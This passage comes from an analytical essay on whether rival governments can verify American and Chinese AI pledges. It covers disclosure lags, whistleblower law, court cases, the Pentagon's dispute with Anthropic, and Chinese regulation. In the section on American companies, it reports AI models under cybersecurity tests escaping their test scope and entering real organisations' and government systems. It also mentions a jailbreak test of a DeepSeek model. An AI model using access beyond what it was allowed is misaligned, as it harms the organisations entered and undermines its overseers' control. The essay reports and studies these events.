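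The fifth step is the weak one, because autocracies might grow in ways that produce less light per unit of output, perhaps through different industries or slower electrification. Martinez checked for differences in the make-up of the economy, urbanisation, access to electricity and the quality of statistics offices. None of these explained the result, but a difference that Martinez didn't check still might.

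His more persuasive evidence is about when and where the gap appears. It is larger in years of low growth and before elections, when a government has more reason to exaggerate. Among poor countries, it appears only after they become too rich for a certain kind of foreign aid and no longer gain by looking poor. The gap also appears in investment and government spending, for which statisticians rely on the government's own information, but not in private consumption, exports or imports. A trading partner keeps its own record of what it bought, so a false export figure is easy to catch. He says in an interview that autocratic governments avoid inflating data that third parties can validate (Harris School of Public Policy, *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*). A difference in industry or electrification probably would not explain all of these patterns.

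His study is more useful to a rival than a single figure of 35% would be, because it shows that the same governments reported honestly, or nearly so, where others could check. The gap also disappeared among countries that had signed up to the IMF's Special Data Dissemination Standard, a set of guidelines for publishing official statistics. Joining is voluntary, so those countries may have been more honest to begin with.

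China had one of the largest gaps in the earlier version of the study. Official figures showed its economy growing to more than 3.3 times its 1992 size by 2008, and the correction reduced this to a little under 2.5 times. Other researchers have found no manipulation in China, or even that official figures understated growth. Martinez mentions evidence that Chinese provincial officials exaggerate the growth they report to Beijing. To the extent that they do, the central government is repeating false figures it was given, and it has less control over its officials than it appears to from abroad.

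The size of the estimate is less certain than its direction. The earlier version, which covered 179 countries up to 2008, put the exaggeration in the most autocratic regimes at between 15% and 30%. The relationship between light and GDP also varies widely between countries, and researchers who allow for this get markedly smaller estimates of manipulation.

The satellite data also have faults. Older sensors could not measure light above a certain brightness, so they missed growth in bright city centres. They also recorded light spilling over into dark areas nearby. Regan (2025) describes a new series for 1992 to 2023 that corrects for both problems and for the change between satellite systems. In several low-income settings, it predicts local development better than the uncorrected data, especially over time and for small areas. Repeating Martinez's comparison using the new series would be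 a good test of his result.

Martinez's method uses democracies as the baseline, so it measures how much more autocracies exaggerate and would miss any exaggeration common to both. Democracies may manipulate their figures too, and he cites research on European governments that used creative accounting to get around the European Union's budget rules.

The 35% is also not a probability, so a rival can't use it directly to estimate how likely a government is to break a pledge. A government may routinely overstate its growth figures and still keep a promise about weapons, because the motives and risks differ.

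### What regime type can predict

In 2020, the political scientists Susan Hyde and Elizabeth Saunders offered a way to reconcile these findings. They argued that a country's type of government determines how much a domestic audience initially constrains its leader, and that the leader can then tighten or loosen the constraint. A president can loosen it by keeping a decision within a small circle of officials or avoiding a vote in the legislature. An autocrat can tighten it by making retreat politically risky, for example by encouraging nationalist protests. Democratic leaders may be more constrained on average, but on a given issue, a democratic leader may be less constrained than a particular autocrat.

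On this view, a rival that knows nothing else about a country can reasonably start from its political system when judging a pledge. The political system becomes less useful as the rival learns who approved the pledge, who could punish a breach and who would find out about one. In secret military work, a democracy's leader may already have loosened most of the usual constraints, as American officials did when they did not tell President Clinton about the germ plant in Nevada.

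## What outsiders can see of American AI companies, and what Washington can compel

A country's political system is only a starting point for judging its pledges. A rival can learn more from how bad news about the country's AI companies comes out. In 2026, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got into other people's computer systems, mostly during safety tests. None of this broke a treaty, but each company had some reason to keep quiet, so the incidents are a rough test of whether problems at American AI companies become public. The companies' dealings with the US government that year are a test of what it can compel them to do.

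### How the incidents came out

The break-in at Hugging Face, the platform for AI developers, became public fastest. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16, reported that the company had detected an intrusion by an AI agent system earlier that week. On July 21 OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the intruders were its own models, which it had been testing for hacking ability.

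Outsiders heard about the break-in within days, but they waited three months for the full story of the warning signs that came before it. In *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, Metz and Stone describe a report that OpenAI published on August 26, which said that one of its teams had noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the internet.

OpenAI's July announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began a review on July 23 and went through 141,006 test runs. By the next day it had found three incidents in which its Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations, the earliest in April. It published its findings on July 30. Meta disclosed a similar case about a week later, according to ABC News' *A timeline of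 developments in AI safety* (2026).

Irregular, an outside testing company, ran the tests in the Anthropic and Meta cases and also tested Google's Gemini. Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Irregular notified the laboratories concerned in late July. Gemini had got into three companies' systems in May. According to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*, Google at first chose not to publish this because, it said, the model had done no damage. Google confirmed the incidents on September 18, after The Wall Street Journal asked about them.

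The slowest notification was to Australia. On June 18 an OpenAI agent got into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12. On September 10 the company emailed an inbox that the responsible agency keeps for security tips from the public. AP's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on September 24 and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell his government.

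| Incident | First public disclosure | Who disclosed it | Lag from the incident | Lag from when the AI company knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models enter three organisations, from April | July 30 | Anthropic | 3–4 months | 6 days |
| Gemini enters three companies, May | September 18 | The Wall Street Journal, with Google's confirmation | about 4 months | 7–8 weeks |
| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal, June 18 | September 24 | Australia's prime minister | 14 weeks | at least 6 weeks |
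| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face, July | July 16 | Hugging Face | a few days | the victim published first |

The last column separates the time before a company knew about an incident from the time it knew but had not disclosed it. Nearly all of Anthropic's lag came before it knew, and it published within a week of finding out. Google's lag was a mixture, since it knew for seven or eight weeks before it confirmed anything. In the Australian case, up to 55 days passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, another 29 before it sent the email and another 14 before the prime minister spoke. The Australian government was responsible for some of those last 14 days, because the email's contents took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials.

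These incidents came out within months, much sooner than the four years it took for news of the CIA's model germ bomb, but they were accidents with victims outside the company rather than secret projects. An intruder leaves traces on machines that the company doesn't control, so a security team like Hugging Face's may notice. A company that trains a model beyond an agreed size does so on its own machines, leaving outsiders no broken system to investigate.

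Outsiders can also find incidents from the traces that AI agents leave on machines outside the companies. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) draws on public records from a web security service and a Portuguese web archive. It reports failed attempts to hack the US Department of Education and Canada's national library, along with less aggressive probing of many other official sites. Transluce, a research laboratory that studies AI behaviour, published the paper. According to Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia*, Transluce traced agents' activity back to March 6, more than four months before Hugging Face's announcement.

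This research resembles external monitoring more than domestic exposure, although most of the researchers seem to work at American institutions. The records are public, so a team in Beijing could search them too, without needing a free American press. An American government that wanted to suppress the findings would have little power over a Portuguese archive.

### Incidents that nobody has reported

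Like the table on germ weapons research, this one leaves out incidents that never surfaced, because they have no lag to record. It also leaves out incidents that have yet to surface. Suppose half of all incidents come out after three months and the other half after three years. Someone who looked in December 2026 at incidents since April would see only those that took three months, and would conclude that all incidents come out that quickly.

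Several incidents suggest that the missing part could be large, because only the people who caused them could have revealed them. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations its models had entered, and neither had noticed anything. Australia's security agencies had not detected the Medicare breach either, and Albanese's inquiry will examine why.

The disclosures also depended on one another. Hugging Face's security team caught an intruder, which led to OpenAI's announcement. That announcement led Anthropic to search its records, and Irregular then warned its other clients. If Hugging Face had been less alert in July, Anthropic might never have looked for the April incidents. The table is therefore closer to one success with several consequences than to four separate successes, which would be much better evidence that secrets generally come out.

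Statisticians can estimate how many cases two searches have both missed. If one search finds *a* incidents, a second finds *b*, and *c* incidents turn up in both, the estimated total is *ab*/*c*. For example, if the searches found 20 and 10 incidents, with 5 in common, the estimated total would be about 40. Together they would have found 25 of these, leaving about 15 undiscovered. A smaller overlap suggests that more incidents remain undiscovered.

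OpenAI's internal review and Transluce's search of public records might one day support such a calculation, though neither has published a full list. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites* gives a hint of the overlap. When The New York Times reported on activity at three federal bodies, OpenAI confirmed two of the incidents and said it was still investigating the attempt on the Education Department, which Transluce had described. The formula would probably still underestimate the total, because it assumes that the two searches are independent, when both are more likely to find conspicuous incidents and miss well-hidden ones.

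### Whistleblowers

The exposure argument depends mainly on insiders speaking out, but they played little visible part in these disclosures. The Wall Street Journal may have had an inside source for the Gemini story. A victim, a company's management and a foreign prime minister each first disclosed one of the other three cases.

An earlier leak in 2026 looks more like what the argument predicts, though its source does not seem to have been a troubled employee. In April, a small group of people in a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted because it considered it dangerous. Bloomberg broke the story, citing a person familiar with the matter, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The source supported the story with screenshots and a live demonstration, which suggests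 someone in or near the group of users.

AI companies have used contracts to discourage employees from talking. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024. To keep nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned, he would have had to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. He refused. OpenAI backed down only after press coverage, and the law would have given him little help.

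In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter about a second obstacle. Most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but the dangers these employees worried about were not illegal. Their confidentiality agreements were also broad enough to cover almost anything they had seen at work.

Even a good law may not reassure employees. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that her objections had nothing to do with the dismissal and gave a different reason, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case, and that her former colleagues will have formed their own views about why she was dismissed.

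Some insiders speak anyway. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and said publicly that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, as Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports. His warning got a great deal of attention, but it was about his colleagues' beliefs, and a rival checking a pledge needs details such as the size of a training run or the date somebody switched off a safeguard.

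California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the best-known state law protecting AI whistleblowers. It forbids developers of the most capable models to punish employees whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks for reporting such a danger to the authorities or to their own managers. An engineer who schedules training runs and notices a forbidden one might therefore have no claim under the law, and neither would a contractor. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments.

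A federal bill would protect more people. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). They could report security weaknesses that might let foreigners steal AI technology, breaches of federal law on AI, and a company's failure to deal with a specific danger to the public. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. It was still pending in early November.

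Suppose Congress passed the bill and an engineer then discovered that her company was breaking an American pledge to China. A president's promise to another president isn't a federal law unless Congress makes it one, so she could not rely on the part of the bill about breaches of law. She would have to argue that the company was neglecting a specific danger, which is hard to show if it has only trained a larger model than the two presidents agreed to.

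Both measures are also meant mainly to bring information to American officials. That helps against company evasion, because Washington can't stop what it doesn't know about. It does much less for Beijing, which would hear of a report only if those officials passed it on or somebody leaked it. If Washington had approved the breach, an engineer who reported it would be telling the people responsible. Treaties could in principle protect whistleblowers who take their reports beyond American officials.

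### Courts

Lawsuits can expose documents that employees would not dare to leak. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the company in 2024 over its shift from a charity towards a for-profit business. The case has made public founders' emails from as early as 2015, private notes from 2017 by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and sworn testimony from Ilya Sutskever, its former chief scientist. Sutskever described a long memo he sent to board members before they briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023.

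These are much more candid than a press release, and Musk's lawyers could question the witnesses under oath. But Sutskever's testimony became public only about two years after the events, and Brockman's notes more than eight years after he wrote them. The documents also concern the issues in dispute, which were money, control and OpenAI's charitable purpose. A court orders a company to hand over papers relevant to a legal claim, and a foreign government that wants to check a training limit has no such claim. The disclosures also depended on a billionaire who had a grievance and could pay for years of litigation.

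Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon revealed information closer to what an AI pledge would cover. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude, but the company refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), published on the conservative opinion site PJ Media, reports that the court record describes Claude refusing some government requests that involved threat assessments and classified documents. It also mentions a disagreement over a sensitive military operation abroad, which made officials doubt that the model would work when they needed it.

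Outsiders normally cannot learn how a military customer and its AI supplier get along, but the record of the Pentagon's quarrel with its supplier came out within months. It shows readers in Beijing that the Pentagon fought to remove a contractual ban on fully autonomous weapons in the same year that Bessent said Trump had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. The two positions are compatible, since a department can object to a supplier's veto without planning to build the weapon. But this kind of information makes a rival trust American pledges less, and it became public only because an American company could take its own defence ministry to court.

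### Congress and the regulators

Officials can demand information without waiting for a leak or a lawsuit. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed the same month that it was investigating several AI companies.

How much a rival learns from such inquiries depends on what the investigators publish. The FTC can order a company to produce documents and answer questions, but it normally keeps the material confidential unless it brings a case or issues a report. A Senate committee can hold a public hearing, but it may settle instead for a letter and a private briefing. By late September, neither inquiry had produced anything comparable to the reports the companies published in July and August.

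Australia's parliament did better. Senator Fatima Payman asked for the papers, and the government released almost 100 pages of correspondence about the Medicare breach barely two months after Albanese announced it. Most of the dates in OpenAI's handling of the case come from those pages. Outsiders can therefore learn some of what an American company did through other democracies, at least when the company's mistake affects them.

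By contrast, the agencies in Washington whose websites OpenAI's agents had used did not break the news. OpenAI said it had notified them in the preceding weeks, but the public heard about it from The New York Times. Similarly, Google said it had informed federal authorities about the Gemini incidents, and they evidently did not announce them before the Journal did. A regulator may know a good deal that a company's rivals never learn, which makes it more a means of controlling companies than of exposing what they do.

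### Classified projects

Whistleblowers, courts and legislators can reveal much less about work that is secret by law. This matters most for the Shenzhen understanding on human control, because the most likely breach would be a classified military programme.

People who work on such a programme sign lifelong secrecy agreements, and they can go to prison for giving classified information to a reporter. The law protects those who take a complaint to an inspector general or to the intelligence committees of Congress, but that route keeps the secret inside the government. Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill would protect someone who gave a classified document to a newspaper.

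Judges can exclude evidence on national security grounds, and the government can sometimes use the state secrets privilege to have a whole case dismissed. Members of Congress receive briefings behind closed doors, and the president may inform only eight of them about the most sensitive operations. The FTC investigates businesses, so it cannot investigate an army unit that removes a human approval step from its own software.

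Outside researchers are no better placed. Transluce could find OpenAI's agents because the agents left traces on public websites. A targeting system on a closed military network would leave no such traces, so only staff with security clearances, and possibly survivors, could report that it had made a decision by itself.

The 2026 incidents therefore provide a lot of evidence about commercial AI but very little about military AI. They could reasonably lead a rival to put more trust in a pledge about, for example, testing models before release. The rival should not extend that trust to a pledge about weapons, for which the older American record on secret germ research is more relevant.

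### What Washington can order a company to do

According to the command argument, a democracy will struggle to make its companies keep a promise, and in 2026 Washington had not yet tried hard to do so. The accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September is voluntary. It may well influence what they do, since they want to be on good terms with the president, but officials would have no fine to impose or order to enforce if a company ignored it.

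According to Reuters, senators were still debating whether to give the commerce secretary real powers to demand proof that a developer is taking reasonable care to prevent harm, and to send government auditors to test products. The courts might have a role when the government wants to block a model's release. Trump said in September that existing authorities were adequate, which suggests that he would not sign a bill granting new powers.

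Within about a year of the scientists' report, Beijing put its own supervisors inside all 16 plants that produced the raw material for CFC-11. The American auditors existed only in a draft, and even that draft would have let a company go to court over a decision to block its model. A lawsuit would have slowed enforcement but also created a public record of what the government wanted to stop and why.

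Washington has compelled AI companies to share information when a president wanted it to. In October 2023 Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to order companies to report very large training runs and the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked the order on the day he returned to office in January 2025. A future president could probably try this again, but a rival has to consider how easily the order was revoked, especially when judging a pledge that should outlast the current president.

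The government can also use export controls to restrict foreign buyers' access to advanced chips. An American company needs no export licence to train a model in Texas on chips it bought at home, so these controls are much more useful against other countries' companies than for keeping a promise about American ones.

Individual states have gone further than Washington. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish their safety plans and to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office, usually within 15 days. But most of the incidents the law defines as critical involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, so the breaches of 2026 may not have qualified. The law also exempts these reports from public records requests, so a journalist or a foreign government might see no more than an anonymous summary.

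State laws are an odd basis for a national pledge. The federal government makes the promise, but California decides what companies must report and whom to fine, and it has no duty to serve American foreign policy. Congress could also override these laws. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* describes a House draft from June that would require independent safety audits and incident reports while overriding state laws on model development for three years. The Senate negotiators were considering a similar override. If Congress passed the override but weakened the audit and reporting requirements, the federal government would have less power over AI companies than the states have now.

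No general federal law requires an American company to tell Washington about an accident, and this gap matters first for the incident channel with China. Google informed federal authorities about Gemini, and OpenAI told the agencies whose sites its agents had visited, but each company decided what to report and when. Altman has conceded that OpenAI did not disclose some incidents as quickly as it would have liked.

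Companies did restrain themselves in 2026. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September, a day after it disclosed the activity on government websites, and then delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers were worried. These were substantial steps, and bad publicity may have contributed to them. But OpenAI announced them as its own decisions and can reverse them the same way. A rival could treat them as evidence of one company's caution, but not as evidence that Washington can make a careless company stop.

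### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The strongest pressure Washington put on an AI company in 2026 was for fewer limits. Thubron, in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*, traces the dispute to negotiations over a $200 million contract that Anthropic had signed in July 2025. In February 2026, after the company refused to drop its two restrictions, the Pentagon called it a "supply chain risk", a label it made formal in March. Officials usually reserve that label for suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries, and Anthropic was reportedly the first American company to receive it. Military contractors had to certify that they were not using Claude in their work for the department.

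The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which ruled differently. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled the Pentagon's action under the first law unlawful. That law defines the risk as the possibility that an adversary might sabotage or maliciously subvert a government system, and openly stating a contract term is neither sabotage nor malicious subversion.

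On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the action under the second law. This law covers "any person" able to deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology, so the Pentagon didn't have to show bad intent. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the question turned "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that her colleagues had stretched the word "manipulate" beyond what Congress meant. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

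After seven months, the government had won the right to stop buying from Anthropic and to keep government contractors from using Claude on military work. It had not obtained Claude without the two restrictions, which was its original goal. Other federal agencies could still use the model. So Washington largely had the power of a big customer, and a company could refuse its demands if it was willing to lose the business.

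Purchasing power would be even less effective at enforcing a pledge of restraint. The Pentagon can write a limit into its contracts and drop a supplier that ignores it. But a company that secretly trains a larger model than the pledge allows is probably seeking commercial customers, and it may have no military contract to lose. To enforce the pledge then, Washington would need auditors and powers to block a release, both of which senators were still debating.

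The dispute also complicates the assumption that a government strong enough to command its companies is a safer partner. Anthropic's own ban on fully autonomous weapons did much of what the Shenzhen understanding is supposed to do. It was more precise than anything Bessent or Xi said, and the company had built restrictions into the model, so an officer could not simply ignore them. A supplier that could legally refuse made it slightly harder for the state to cheat. Since the September ruling, the Pentagon has been free to replace that supplier with one that asks for no such limit.

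## What outsiders can see of Chinese AI companies, and what Beijing can compel

As far as outsiders know, no Chinese AI company has sued its own government the way Anthropic sued the Pentagon. Chinese officials can keep a chatbot off the market, stop an engineer at the border and undo the sale of a company. According to the command argument, such powers are a reason to believe Beijing's AI pledges. Whether that is right depends on how reliably the companies obey and what officials have used the powers for.

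### Registration before release

Since August 2023, companies have had to register generative AI services that could sway public opinion before offering them to the Chinese public. They register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, after testing the model on a bank of at least 2,000 questions. Under a technical standard from February 2024, the model has to refuse at least 95% of one set of questions, such as requests for banned political content, and no more than 5% of another set that it should answer. The CAC publishes the names of registered services and had listed 302 by the end of 2024.

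Companies have complied with the political part. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China’s AI Debate*, notes that tests of the major Chinese models have found systematic limits on answers about subjects such as Tiananmen, Taiwan and Xi. Anyone abroad can repeat such a test by asking a model about these subjects.

The same models seem to have much weaker safeguards against other dangers. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and wants tighter export controls, and the US government is not neutral either, but DeepSeek publishes its models, so sceptics can repeat this test too. If the result holds, the most likely explanation is that companies worked hardest on what the regulator checked.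 A rival would therefore want to know what Chinese officials plan to measure under an AI pledge.

Registration also has a large gap because the 2023 rules exempt models that a company trains but never offers to the Chinese public. The rules therefore would not stop a company from secretly exceeding a limit on training, and Beijing would have to write a new rule to prevent that.

### The chatbot companions

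The CAC's rules on humanlike AI services took effect on July 15, 2026. Providers must warn users against excessive use and step in when someone shows signs of addiction, according to The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas*. They must not train models on sensitive conversations.

The biggest companies acted before the deadline. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reported on July 5 that ByteDance's Doubao, which has more than 300 million monthly users, would disable its customised features on July 15, and that Alibaba's Qwen would disable its humanlike agents on July 10. Tencent's Yuanbao had already made the change in June. Users had been building virtual boyfriends and girlfriends, unlicensed therapists and copies of pop idols with these features.

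This looks like prompt obedience, and the evidence is good because the companies notified their own users. But the rules restrict companion services without banning them, so the companies went further than they had to. *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that Doubao gave "product adjustment" as its reason. It also quotes an analyst who thought the companies wanted to spend less on a service with poor commercial prospects. The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* adds that Doubao directed users to a separate companion app, so part of the service may have moved there.

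Users can see when ByteDance removes a feature, but not whether it still trains on their sensitive conversations. A limit on training frontier models would be just as hard to check from outside.

### Chips, passports and a blocked sale

Beijing has also told companies what not to buy. Trump said in the spring of 2026 that it had broadly refused to let them purchase Nvidia's H200 chips because "they want to develop their own", according to ACS's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*. The evidence is better for an earlier case. In 2025 Chinese officials discouraged purchases of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with American export rules. That November, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter and that large orders had never materialised. She blamed competition in China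 as well as geopolitics. Nvidia wanted those sales and could face penalties for misreporting them, so its accounts are better evidence of compliance than statements from Chinese buyers would be.

Limits on travel are harder to confirm. In May 2026 unnamed sources told Bloomberg that AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed official approval to go abroad. The Straits Times carried the report as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Neither the industry ministry nor the two companies commented, and it was unclear how many people the limits covered. In September the government openly imposed exit bans on people it considered a danger to industrial or technological security, as The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reported. Later that month, Bloomberg's sources said some executives'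 spouses and children needed permission too, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA.

These limits seem meant to keep talent and technology at home, but they also make defection much harder. An engineer whose children can't travel has one more reason to stay and keep quiet. That matters because defectors can reveal what a government hides. The decisive evidence about Soviet germ weapons came from a scientist who defected.

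Meta agreed to pay $2 billion for Manus, an AI company that had started in China and moved its head office to Singapore. Despite the move, Chinese authorities opened an investigation, reportedly barred two of the company's co-founders from leaving China, and eventually blocked the sale on national security grounds. The order to undo the sale is public, but outsiders can't easily tell whether Meta kept any know-how it had already acquired.

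### The Party inside the company

Chinese law requires companies to accommodate Communist Party organisations, and the Party's constitution calls for one wherever three or more Party members work. ByteDance is a rare case in which outsiders can see some of the effect. In April 2018 regulators closed its joke app, Neihan Duanzi, for vulgar content. The next day its founder, Zhang Yiming, published an apology promising to strengthen Party work in the company and to expand its team of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1% of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and one of its three board seats, and the change appeared in the public company register.

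The letter shows that the founder gave in, but he had just lost an app and may have done so without advice from a Party committee. Outsiders can see almost nothing of what such committees do about AI. No known public record shows one stopping or ordering a training run.

### Campaigns and local protection

China enforces many rules through campaigns, in which officials act intensively for a few months and then turn to something else. In April 2025 the CAC began a campaign against misuse of AI, including unregistered services. By June it said it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products. The regulator therefore seems active, but many products had apparently been breaking the rules, some perhaps since registration began twenty months before the campaign.

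Local governments have reason to go easy on companies because they want growth, tax revenue and prestige. The best-documented examples come from pollution control. In Linfen, Shanxi province, the head of the environment bureau had people interfere with six national air monitoring stations about a hundred times in 2017 and 2018 to make the air look cleaner. The central government discovered the tampering, and a court convicted him and 15 others. Foam makers had similar local help in the CFC-11 affair.

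There is no comparable public case of a city shielding an AI laboratory from a safety rule, but some cities have a motive to do so. In 2025, state funds in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in Zhipu, the developer also known as Z.ai. If officials in one of those cities had to inspect the company, their city would have a financial stake in the outcome.

Pinduoduo, one of China's largest online retailers, got around the rules without any obvious local protector. In 2023 security researchers found that versions of its Android app exploited weaknesses in phones to spy on users and interfere with rival apps. Current and former employees told CNN that a team of about 100 had looked for such weaknesses since 2020, and that the company at first targeted users in rural areas and small towns to lower the risk of exposure. Pinduoduo rejected the claim that its app was malicious. The industry ministry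 had regularly published lists of apps that broke privacy rules, but Pinduoduo was not on them. When a Chinese security expert suggested online that regulators did not understand the code, censors removed his post the next day. By then a Chinese security firm had already described the technique publicly, without naming the company.

### Copying American models

Distillation means training an AI model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledged in February that companies often do this with their own models, but accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing it to Claude without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The White House made a similar accusation in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On September 8 the FBI and two other American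 security agencies said the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

Anthropic blamed Alibaba for the largest campaign, which it said involved more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July. OpenAI said on September 30 that it had traced part of another campaign to people linked to Moonshot. Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI giants DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* describes a network of more than 15,000 users that OpenAI had shut down by July 28.

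All these accusers have an interest in the matter. Anthropic and OpenAI are protecting their products, and Washington wants to stay ahead of China. The two companies also hold most of the evidence. In October The Information, an American technology publication, reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had trained their latest models on answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) points out that nobody had independently published account records or training data to support the claim. Moonshot has denied building its models by distillation.

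China's Commerce Ministry called the September advisory groundless. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes the ministry's argument that distillation is common and that some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry also objected to security agencies intervening in ordinary business, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). Xinhua's report doesn't mention the fraudulent accounts, which are a large part of the American complaint.

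Even if every allegation is true, the copying is weak evidence about whether Beijing can control its companies. Beijing had not promised to prevent it and calls it normal, so the companies were not defying their government. The phrase about "awareness" also adds little, because anyone who read the news knew of the allegations after February.

### Police data on Anthropic's servers

Another accusation in the same dispute is more revealing because it concerns something Beijing did not want. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 10, 2026) alleged that DeepSeek and Moonshot had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, while the customers thought they were using a Chinese model.

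Some of those requests were sensitive. Engineers working on a case-management system for a city police force sent data comparing a person's movements with police records and identity numbers. Other requests contained footage from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu, some of them near military facilities, according to Asianet Newsable's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Reportedly Face China Scrutiny Over Anthropic Claims*. The article attributes more than 12.1 million exchanges over 14 days to DeepSeek and over 23 million between May and July to Moonshot. NDTV Profit's *China Probes AI Startups DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Claude Data Routing, Breaches* (2026) reports nearly 300,000 customer requests for Moonshot over ten days. The two Moonshot figures may count different things, since a company can also send its own questions.

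The CAC summoned all seven companies that Anthropic had named, then focused on DeepSeek and Moonshot. It sent officials to their offices to interview executives and staff, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks* (2026). These details come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information for *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, and they became public within twelve days of Anthropic's report.

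Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, notes that the CAC did not focus on Alibaba, whose alleged copying was the largest. The CAC was looking for leaked Chinese data, and a company can copy Claude on a huge scale without leaking any, so this may not be favouritism towards a national champion.

If Anthropic's account is right, two of China's best-known AI companies sent police data to an American competitor, and Beijing seems to have learned of it from that competitor. Few rules matter more to the Chinese state than those on security data, yet the CAC's powers had neither prevented the breach nor revealed it. Once the CAC knew, it could reach the companies' offices within days. In the foam makers' case, too, control became effective only after foreigners had found the problem.

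### What an outsider can check

Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with enough computing power can run and examine the models, which most leading American laboratories don't allow. Outsiders can use the weights to test what a model can do and what it refuses, but they can learn little from them about how the company trained it. They also learn nothing about the models a company withholds, and according to Anthropic, Chinese laboratories increasingly withhold their best ones.

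Technical papers offer more on training, and outsiders can partly check them with arithmetic. In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, and that this had taken 2.66 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. A common rule of thumb estimates the calculations needed as 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters (the weights) active for each token and *D* is the number of tokens. For V3, with 37 billion active parameters, this gives:

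6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations

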